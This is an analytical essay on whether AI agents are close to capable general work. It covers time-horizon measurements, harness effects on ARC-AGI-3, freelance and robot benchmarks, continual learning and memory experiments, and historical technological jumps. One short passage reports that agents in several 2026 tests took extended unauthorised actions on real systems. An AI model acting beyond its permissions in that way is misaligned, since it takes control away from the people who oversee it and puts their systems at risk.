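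Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the companies' data to estimate an 80% horizon on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data would give, because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam couldn't make an estimate for Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

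### Why the two measures differ so much

Naam says that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times too high for OpenAI's work and 41 times too high for Google's. His figures imply that those estimates are about nine hours and six hours, respectively. Naam projected them from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points.

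The gaps shrink to about 12 and 21 times if we use the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR actually measured for Mythos Preview. This comparison is also rough, because the companies' staff were using different and mostly newer models.

One reason for the gap is that the estimates are based on different people. METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI estimates how long its own kind of research work takes people who know the code. Naam notes that METR thought a specialist might be up to ten times faster than its contractors. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of those contractors more than two and a half hours. A full tenfold difference would account for nearly all of the twelvefold gap at OpenAI, but only about half of the gap at Google.

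Real tasks are also messier than METR's. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can understand them without asking anybody and a program can check the result. A researcher may ask an agent to find out "why the run looks odd" when half the relevant facts are in last week's conversation. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result rather than a program running tests.

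The 80% horizon is, besides, an extremely sensitive number when some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours, but a certain share of what people ask for is doomed from the start because a password has expired or the request makes no sense:

| Requests that fail whatever their length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 5.2 hours |
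| 15% | 12.2 hours | 84 minutes |
| 19% | 11.1 hours | 17 minutes |

In this example, requests that are certain to fail barely affect the 50% horizon, but they can cut the 80% horizon from half a working day to minutes. If they make up 20% or more of all requests, there is no 80% horizon.

OpenAI's figures suggest something like this is happening. If agents had a constant chance of failure per hour, doubling the length of a task would square their chance of success, so agents that complete 46% of the shorter tasks would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long. OpenAI reports 35%. A large part of the failures must therefore come from something other than length. Selection may also explain some of the difference, if researchers delegate a six-hour task only when they think the agent can do it.

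Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing slowly. OpenAI's figure for 80% success rose far less between June and October than predicted by METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress. He may be right that progress on real work is slower, but in the example above, a rise in the doomed share from 15% to 17.5% would cancel out a doubling of the agent's half-life. Researchers who trust their agents more may well give them vaguer requests, and OpenAI says that delegation of higher-level work has become more common. However, Naam tried to correct for ambiguous requests and found that the uncertainty didn't change his overall conclusions.

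The failures matter even if these explanations are right. An employee who notices that a request makes no sense and asks about it is more useful than one who can only do clearly specified work. The definition of a capable general agent includes that ability, but METR's chart mostly doesn't measure it. Agents may not need a new method to close the whole gap, since part of what they lack is information that an employee picks up in the office. An insurer could supply some of that by letting the agent read old correspondence.

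### Why people pay for agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly despite the failure rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another internal survey, 27 out of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. These figures may overstate the agents' value, because the researchers weren't spending their own money and their employer sells the product.

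An agent with a 46% success rate can still save a researcher time. Suppose the researcher gives it a task that would take them three hours, checks the result and redoes the work when it is wrong. Redoing takes an average of 97 minutes per task, so using the agent saves time as long as checking takes less than 83 minutes. If checking takes ten minutes, the researcher saves 73 minutes out of 180.

An agent that often fails is useful only if checking catches its mistakes. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct. Code with good tests is quick to check. Checking a legal opinion properly may take nearly as long as writing it, in which case an agent that succeeds half the time saves no time. Agents may have spread first through programming more because code is easy to check than because they are better at it than at other work.

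Researchers still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the people who pretrained GPT-6 Astra said every central idea came from a person and models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack "research taste".

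People also check agents' work for safety, because in several 2026 tests agents took extended unauthorised actions on real systems. An agent that needs such checks doesn't meet the "little supervision" part of the definition, however good its work is.

### Unfamiliar environments

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to try actions, notice what they do, work out the goal and then achieve it efficiently. A person can usually learn such a game in a few minutes. An agent playing one can't benefit from having already read about the subject.

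The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

When the record of a task grows too long for the model to use well, the harness may shorten old material, keep the model's notes and drop the rest. This is called context management, and it matters a great deal in games without instructions. An agent that learns that a blue tile opens a door, for example, has to remember this for hundreds of later moves.

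The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness. Astra could evidently explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules, but on the standard harness it often failed to keep or use what it had found. The higher score is evidence against the 2025 view that models can't discover new rules, and it supports Brockman's view that the mechanism of memory is a detail, at least for tasks of this size.

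A defender of premise (a) could correctly say that the harness makes up for something the model lacks, but the premise says that the missing thing needs a breakthrough, and OpenAI supplied this one with software. A stronger objection is that OpenAI may have developed its features with long interactive tasks like these in mind, or trained Astra to rely on them. The standard harness would then make Astra look worse than it is, while the adapted one might not help as much on other tasks. The result would be more convincing if OpenAI had finalized the harness before anyone outside the company wrote the games.

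Harnesses usually matter less than this on METR's software tasks. When METR moved its tests to new infrastructure in January, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, both within the margin of error. An agent working on code can reread the files, so it depends less on remembering what it has seen. Much office work falls between the two, with some of the facts in a database and others in conversations with colleagues.

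The games are also much simpler than a workplace. They respond immediately and in the same way every time, and a player who makes a mistake can start again. It would be hard to build such a game around the insurer's slow surveyor, because the agent would learn about the delay only once, three weeks later.

### Computer use and freelance work

Agents have been much weaker at operating ordinary software than at writing it. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to computer use and self-driving. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different absolute levels. It estimated the horizon for computer use at only about two minutes, when the horizon for software engineering had already passed an hour. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

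Agents' scores on short computer tasks have since caught up with people's. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting on a real desktop. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and when the benchmark was released, the best model completed 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. Most of the tasks take a person a few minutes, and the human testers were students who didn't necessarily know the programs well, so matching them is a modest standard for office work. Still, the result removes at least a large part of one item from Karpathy's 2025 list of what agents were bad at.

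The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing a whole job. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A typical project had taken about eleven and a half hours. AI agents attempted the same projects, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Common faults were missing or damaged files and poor-quality work.

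That result is more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the agents it describes. It was also roughly what the time horizons of those agents implied. Ord's formula gives GPT-5, with its half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, about a 3% chance of completing a project of eleven and a half hours. The chance would rise to 82% for an agent with a half-life of 40 hours.

The index is therefore a good test of how to interpret METR's chart. If agents with week-long horizons now complete most of these projects, the 2025 score was low mainly because the projects were long, and existing methods have largely solved that problem. If the agents still fail on most of them, the difficulty is the kind of work, perhaps judging whether a drawing looks right or knowing what a client will accept. Even a high score would leave out a good deal of freelance work, because the researchers excluded projects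 that required talking to the client.

### Robots

Robots do best at one task in one place. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had spent eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. The work was useful, but the parts, the machine and the movements hardly varied.

Household robots have to cope with homes that vary widely. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, putting dishes in a sink and straightening a bed. It worked slowly and made mistakes that a person would not. That autumn, the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot and planned to have a human operator guide it remotely through chores it couldn't yet do.

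The companies reported these results themselves, and none gave a success rate comparable to METR's. Robots also face different obstacles from agents that work on computers. A robot can't undo breaking a glass, and it can't practice in a thousand copies of a real kitchen. A discovery that helped robots learn new movements quickly could be a breakthrough in robotics without helping a computer agent handle vague requests.

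## Whether agents can learn from their own experience

An agent that once failed to allow for the insurer's slow surveyor may make the same mistake next month, because its model hasn't changed since the developer released it. Researchers name continual learning as the missing capability more often than any other, so it is the natural test of premise (b), that today's systems lack one thing.

### Why a deployed model doesn't learn

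A model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google AI’s Jeff Dean and Hugging Face’s CEO are backing*, quotes an example from Charles Packer, whose company sells memory software. A user tells a model about a peanut allergy and then asks for recipes in a new conversation, but the model has no information about the allergy.

Developers have both practical and technical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. The same weights serve millions of customers, and every change would require new safety tests. The technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new experience overwrites old skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. The network lost most of the first skill while learning the second.

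Two weights are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a tiny model scores water claims for an insurer:

score = w₁ × water + w₂ × sudden

"Water" is 1 if water caused the damage, and "sudden" is 1 if the damage happened suddenly. A score of 1 means pay and 0 means refuse. The model was trained only on burst pipes, which are sudden, and training left w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0. The next claims are for slow leaks, which the policy excludes. The trainer corrects the model by moving each weight by half the error times that weight's input.

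| Claim | Right score | Before | After five corrections on slow leaks | After long training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Slow leak | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |

The model has learned to refuse slow leaks and now refuses burst pipes too. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would get both right, but training on a slow leak can't change w₂, because its "sudden" input is 0. It can only change w₁, which the model also used for burst pipes. Large networks have billions of weights, but their skills share them in a similar way.

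Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents the damage, as the last column shows. Developers can do this when they train a new version, but an insurer can't easily do it with a model it rents because it lacks the original training data and the computing power.

### Long context and written notes

The simplest way around frozen weights is to keep the whole record of the agent's work in the context window, an approach Hassabis compared to duct tape. Quality suffers even before the window is full. Anthropic says models gradually become less precise at finding facts and reasoning across the context as it gets longer.

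An agent can also keep notes in files and read them at the start of its next session. Anthropic offers this as a product, described in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, and developers can inspect and edit the files. Besides plain facts, the notes can contain executable skills, workflows, reflections on past attempts and playbooks, all of which *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) lists. In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature it calls "dreaming". Between sessions, a model reviews past work and stored notes, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the files, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*.

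Notes can also cause interference. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an instruction that an agent learned from one family of code repairs could hurt its work on others. Retrieving only the notes for the family at hand raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. This interference is much easier to fix than forgetting in a network, because the old notes still exist and can be retrieved more selectively.

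It is harder to tell whether a note is true. Several methods check a note by replaying the task or testing the note on a held-out task, but this is expensive and often impossible once the environment has changed. For example, an insurer can't settle last year's flood claim again to check whether the agent learned the right lesson from it.

### Changing the weights

The third route is to let experience change the network without erasing what it has already learned. Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in November 2025, is one of the better-known attempts. In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, while the weights don't change after training. Nested Learning adds parts that change at speeds between these two.

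The researchers built a network called Hope, which includes a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with an interval of C tokens works roughly like this:

1. While the model reads C tokens, the block's weights stay fixed and the corrections that each token suggests add up.
2. After C tokens, the block applies the accumulated correction and starts again.

Suppose one block updates every thousand tokens and another every million. The first might adapt to today's customer, while the second would change only in response to patterns that persist across hundreds of cases. If the fast block overwrites something useful, the slow one may still contain it.

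Hope did well in small tests. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged about 57% on common-sense reasoning benchmarks, against about 52% for a standard transformer of the same size, but it only slightly beat Titans, an earlier Google design. It was also good at finding facts in long texts. These tests measure how well a network models language and uses its context, not whether it gets better at a job. A longer version of the paper added tests of learning in sequence, including little-known languages, again on models far smaller than commercial ones.

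Other methods reduce forgetting more directly. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then retested its general knowledge. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by only 11% with their method, which updates just the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that RL causes less forgetting than training on worked examples.

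Researchers therefore seem to be gradually reducing forgetting. But a list of facts is easy to learn, and none of these experiments shows a model learning a trade over several months.

### Anthropic's memory experiments

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, is about the second route. Its premise is that an agent "has to decide what’s worth remembering before it knows what’s next". The researchers had two models play the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player earns badges by beating the leaders of gyms, and gave each a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports what they had after about 10,000 steps:

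| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | nearly 1 million | about 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet often created a new file for each battle, object and character. Its notes went out of date as the game moved on, and it once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, and left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money and position.

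Anthropic credits Fable's lead to this selectiveness, but the badges are poor evidence for that. Fable is a much stronger model in every way, and the comparison rests on one run per model, as Thomas notes in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Fable may also have known the game already. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze reports that Fable, while playing the Pokémon Red remake FireRed, wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it.

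A second experiment isolates the effect of a note better. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but had wrongly recorded that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side. Each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the next one. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the session log, then found and corrected the error without being told which note was wrong. The corrected note made the difference in this single case, and Claude reached the next town in just under 2,000 steps.

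Anthropic also tried dreaming on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May. The documents came to some 420 million tokens, hundreds of times what a million-token window can hold. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki of linked pages over 128 sessions. The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured the share of marking criteria the answers met. With the wiki alone, that share rose from 13% early on to 48%. Search alone reached 53%, according to Qubit, and the two together reached 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. On questions that required connecting several sources in a separate set of merger documents, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 87% with the wiki and 73% with direct search.

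The wiki results are about studying more than practising, because the agents organised what Stainless's staff had already written and didn't have to act, see the consequences and adjust. Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to testing learning from experience, because it compares the same model with and without memory as it answers a series of questions about a database. Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 and 0.644, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*.

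### Benchmarks of learning across tasks

That database test comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June. An agent must answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries later, and its reward is the share of its allowed queries that it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five tasks are working in a codebase, mapping radio channels, forecasting disease outbreaks, forecasting sales and playing poker.

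A strong model could score well on all this without learning anything. The benchmark therefore runs each agent twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every question, and calculates:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%. That is about what the best system managed on average over the six tasks. Some of the results were:

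| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a commercial coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
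| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that simply keeping the full record beats systems built to manage memory. Mem0 did as well as the full record with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad (9.4%) than without one (6.2%), though the margins of error overlap.

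I think the more important result is in the top row, if "gain" means what it appears to.

That agent still had access to almost everything it had seen, yet it captured only a quarter of the available improvement, so its main problem was drawing the right lessons. Agents often kept a mistaken early belief after feedback had contradicted it. They gained very little on the codebase, poker and disease tasks, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn in the disease task. However, the maximum score doesn't represent human performance, so people might also fall well short of 100%.

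More capable models also didn't consistently learn more. With the full record in context, the small Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, far more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. This counts somewhat against the idea that better models will automatically learn better. Anthropic's newer figures point the other way. Assuming the maximum score on the database task is 1, memory gave Opus 5.5 a gain of 53%, compared with 43.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on the same task in June. The set-ups may differ, though, and a database's quirks are unusually easy to write down.

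Memory helps more consistently in *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Every set-up with memory scored higher than the same harness without it. Adding a specialised memory system to the harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, so the value of adding one is doubtful.

AgentCL, which Shu and colleagues introduced in June, goes further by testing whether an agent can combine lessons from different tasks. It arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). An insurer's agent, for example, might learn the rule about slow leaks from one case and that the surveyor is slow from another, then need both to handle a new claim.

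### Sessions that never reset

Experience can also make an agent worse. Romain Froger and colleagues (2026) turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for programming, into sequences in which the conversation, files and earlier mistakes carry over. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable on these sequences. The researchers then trained agents by RL on whole sequences instead of single tasks, which made them more reliable, even on kinds of task they had not trained on. Voss gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the paper is still under review.

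*LongDS-Bench* (2026) suggests one cause. In long data analysis sessions, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request late in the session than early on, which left less room for checking. Resetting the session partway through helped agents that had been doing badly but hurt those that had been doing well, because a reset discards useful work along with errors.

Robots show a similar benefit from training on sequences. *CRONOS* (2026) compared robot models trained with the usual frequent resets and with much rarer ones, testing them on four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training led to about equal success on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training with rare resets and 26% after training with frequent ones, and the gap was proportionally larger by the fourth.

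The agents in these experiments don't learn continually in the strict sense, because their weights stay fixed after training. During training, they learn how to act in situations that their own earlier actions have created. If ordinary RL can teach that, it can perhaps also teach an agent to keep better notes and drop beliefs that prove wrong, which would shrink the gap without a breakthrough.

### Skills that nobody can write down

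Defenders of existing methods can propose combining notes with frequent retraining. The agent writes down what it learns at work, and every few months the developer trains a new model, partly on what agents have done. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks apart, which is less time than many new employees take to become useful.

The obvious objection, which Patel made with his saxophone example, is that some skills don't fit into notes. Sensing which customers are lying may be one of them. But the two routes together cover more than either does alone:

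| | Can be written down | Hard to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Common to many employers | Notes or retraining | Retraining |
| Particular to one employer | Notes | Neither, unless the employer trains its own copy |

Knowing how a false insurance claim usually reads belongs in the top right, because a developer could train on cases from many insurers if they agreed to share them. Knowing how a particular team works belongs in the bottom right. An employer can already fine-tune some models, but this risks making the model forget what it learned earlier, and the employer may have only a few hundred relevant cases. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer needed 15 billion examples. Even if a method completely prevented forgetting, the employer's copy would still learn very little from each case.

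Continual learning therefore looks like a poor candidate for the single missing breakthrough, at least if it means a way to update weights safely. Most knowledge of office work can go into notes, and the agents in *Continual Learning Bench* did badly even with full access to their past experience. Their problem was closer to the poor generalisation that Sutskever complains about. One discovery might still fix both problems if it let a model draw the right lesson from a few cases and store it permanently, but it would have to do much more than stop new skills from erasing old ones.

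A long trial could settle most of this. Researchers would give the same unfamiliar job to three groups for six months: new employees, agents with notes and periodic retraining, and agents whose own weights change as they work. The job should include something that people learn but struggle to explain, such as spotting fraud at one particular insurer, and old skills should be retested every month. If the agents with notes kept pace with the employees, keeping weights fixed between retrainings would not be an important limit. If they levelled off while the third group kept improving and forgot nothing, the people who call continual learning the missing piece would be right. Researchers could start smaller by running weight-updating methods on *Continual Learning Bench*, which has so far tested only agents that keep their experience as text.

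## Whether one breakthrough would bring a sudden jump

Premise (d) says that if researchers found a method that let an agent draw the right lesson from a few cases and remember it permanently, capable general agents would follow quickly, without another long period of research. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers have measured how often inventions put a technology far ahead of its previous trend, and reasoning models are a recent example from AI.

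### How often technologies jump

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020. In its hypothetical example, a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed since the previous record, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

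AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends related to inventions that seemed likely to have caused jumps, some of them suggested by the public in return for a bounty. Ten events had caused large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

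Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, that share is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a broader sample of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show a large, robust jump, though its author thought even four might be too many.

A discovery can be very important without putting the obvious measure of progress far ahead of its trend. Both AI trends in the study were smooth. The rating of the best chess program was never ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, was not ten years ahead either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. Penicillin also did not cause a sudden drop below the trend in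 American deaths from syphilis.

These results are weaker evidence against premise (d) than they look. A century of progress is far too high a threshold for a field that went from GPT-2 to Astra in under eight years. The premise would be true if a discovery brought five years of progress in one year, but AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small.

### What the jumps had in common

Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product. The 16 trends that tracked such a feature, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words. The ability to do most computer work is a much broader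 measure than the size of a ship, so a jump in it is less likely than a jump on one benchmark.

Several jumps also happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903 but couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual gains in aircraft speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

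Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

The discovery of high-temperature superconductors is probably the best precedent for premise (d). Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found a related one that worked above 90. The discovery opened up a whole class of materials, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. But these ceramics are brittle, and engineers needed many more years to turn them into useful wire.

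### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for expecting no large jumps in general AI capabilities. The paper measures progress against computation, data and research effort instead of time. If AI greatly increased the amount of research, ten years of progress in one year could still count as continuous. Premise (d) is about calendar time, so it could be true even if DeepMind is right about continuity.

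Shah and colleagues argue partly from base rates, citing AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. They also give a reason to expect the same in AI. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into parts, and if a system needs every part, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Suppose an insurer's agent has to read a claim correctly, apply the right rule and recognise when to ask for help. If it does each 80% of the time, independently of the others, it handles about 51% of claims properly. A discovery that made it perfect at applying rules would raise this to only 64%.

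This reasoning assumes that the failures have separate causes. If they share a cause, as Sutskever suspects, a single discovery could raise all three rates together.

AI systems' average scores across many benchmarks have risen fairly predictably with computation. In one test, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Performance on single tasks is more erratic, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a larger model went from chance to above 90% in one step. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately tricky reasoning task, and each step involved roughly ten times more computation.

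Some apparent jumps come from the way people score a task. Suppose a claim form has ten fields and the insurer counts a form only if every field is right:

| Accuracy on each field | Forms completely right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher would see a modest improvement when scoring single fields but a large jump when scoring whole forms. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain away the jump, because people usually care about the whole form. They also point out that many academic studies vary model size but keep the harness fixed, which could hide large jumps like the one Astra made on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness.

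Nearly all of this evidence comes from scaling up known methods, whereas a breakthrough would by definition be a new one. The researchers accept that a large enough paradigm change could bring "a qualitatively different rate of progress", and say they would then have to rethink their approach to safety. They expect no such change soon, because any rival to current methods would start far behind in expertise and investment. The case for continuity therefore depends largely on the assumption that no such change is near, which people who accept premise (a) already reject.

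Finally, they argue that specific proposals for how a jump might happen are weak. They find the idea of a threshold most persuasive: perhaps a certain level of coherent reasoning makes many new abilities possible at once. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare in them. They also observe that asking a model to write out its steps helps only in models above a certain size, but that above that size, average scores obtained this way rise smoothly.

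The concession deserves more weight than they give it. The 1919 flight depended on crossing a threshold, and employers often set thresholds too. Suppose an insurer will let an agent work unsupervised once it makes fewer than one serious mistake in a thousand claims. If the agent improves from one mistake in 200 claims to one in 900, it still needs supervision, but one more small improvement would let it handle the whole department's claims alone. Thresholds like this could make capable agents arrive suddenly, but ordinary progress can cross them, so a sudden arrival wouldn't prove that a breakthrough had occurred.

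### Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI's o1-preview is the best recent place to look for a sudden jump. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 when o1-preview came out that September. That gain equals about 1.8 years of progress at the pace from GPT-4 to June 2024, which was about 3.3 points a year. Epoch's own estimate of the earlier trend implies roughly 8 points a year, which would make the gain equal to about 0.7 years of progress.

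| Earlier pace | 5.9 points equal | Less the three months that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | 1.8 years | about 1.5 years |
| 8 points a year | 9 months | about 6 months |

On the slower baseline, o1-preview looks like a real jump, though a small one by AI Impacts' standards. On the faster one, it looks like a few months of good progress. It may not have been ahead of the trend at all. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and growth of 8 points a year from there would have taken the record to about 138 by September 2024, two points above o1-preview. But if GPT-4 was itself far ahead of the trend, the following year would look slow by comparison. Whether o1-preview counts as a jump therefore depends on where the trend line starts.

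The change of pace is easier to see. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so the record has risen by about 15 points a year since o1-preview, nearly twice the rate of the faster baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. This resembles the pattern Grace noticed, with a modest jump at the start of a faster trend.

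Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that none of these calculations has a sound unit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. No scale of AI ability works like that. Epoch estimates a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D together, using a formula of this kind:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. The units come from the shape of the curve. Lewis says other curves can fit the results just as well, and they would give different intervals.

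Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference overall and worries more about the benchmarks. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability, steady progress can look like acceleration. Epoch's method can separate this effect from real acceleration only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same basic curve. METR's time horizons also appear to accelerate in 2024, so many people treat the two measures as confirming each other, but Lewis suggests that both may be distorted in the same way.

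Converting points into years has the same problem, because it assumes that a point is worth as much at 135 as at 127. His objection mostly doesn't affect the ranking of models, and it doesn't affect a plain record of what they can do. Whatever the units, o1-preview solved over half of the renamed Blocksworld problems on which GPT-4 had solved almost none.

Testing premise (d) doesn't require a scale either, because people can check whether an agent handles unfamiliar work with little supervision. Agents still needed a lot of supervision two years after o1-preview, so that example counts against the premise.

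### How long ideas took to become products

The publication dates of earlier ideas give another estimate of the delay.

| Idea | Early publication | Product | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google Search's BERT model, October 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
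| RL for reasoning | March 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 2 years 6 months |

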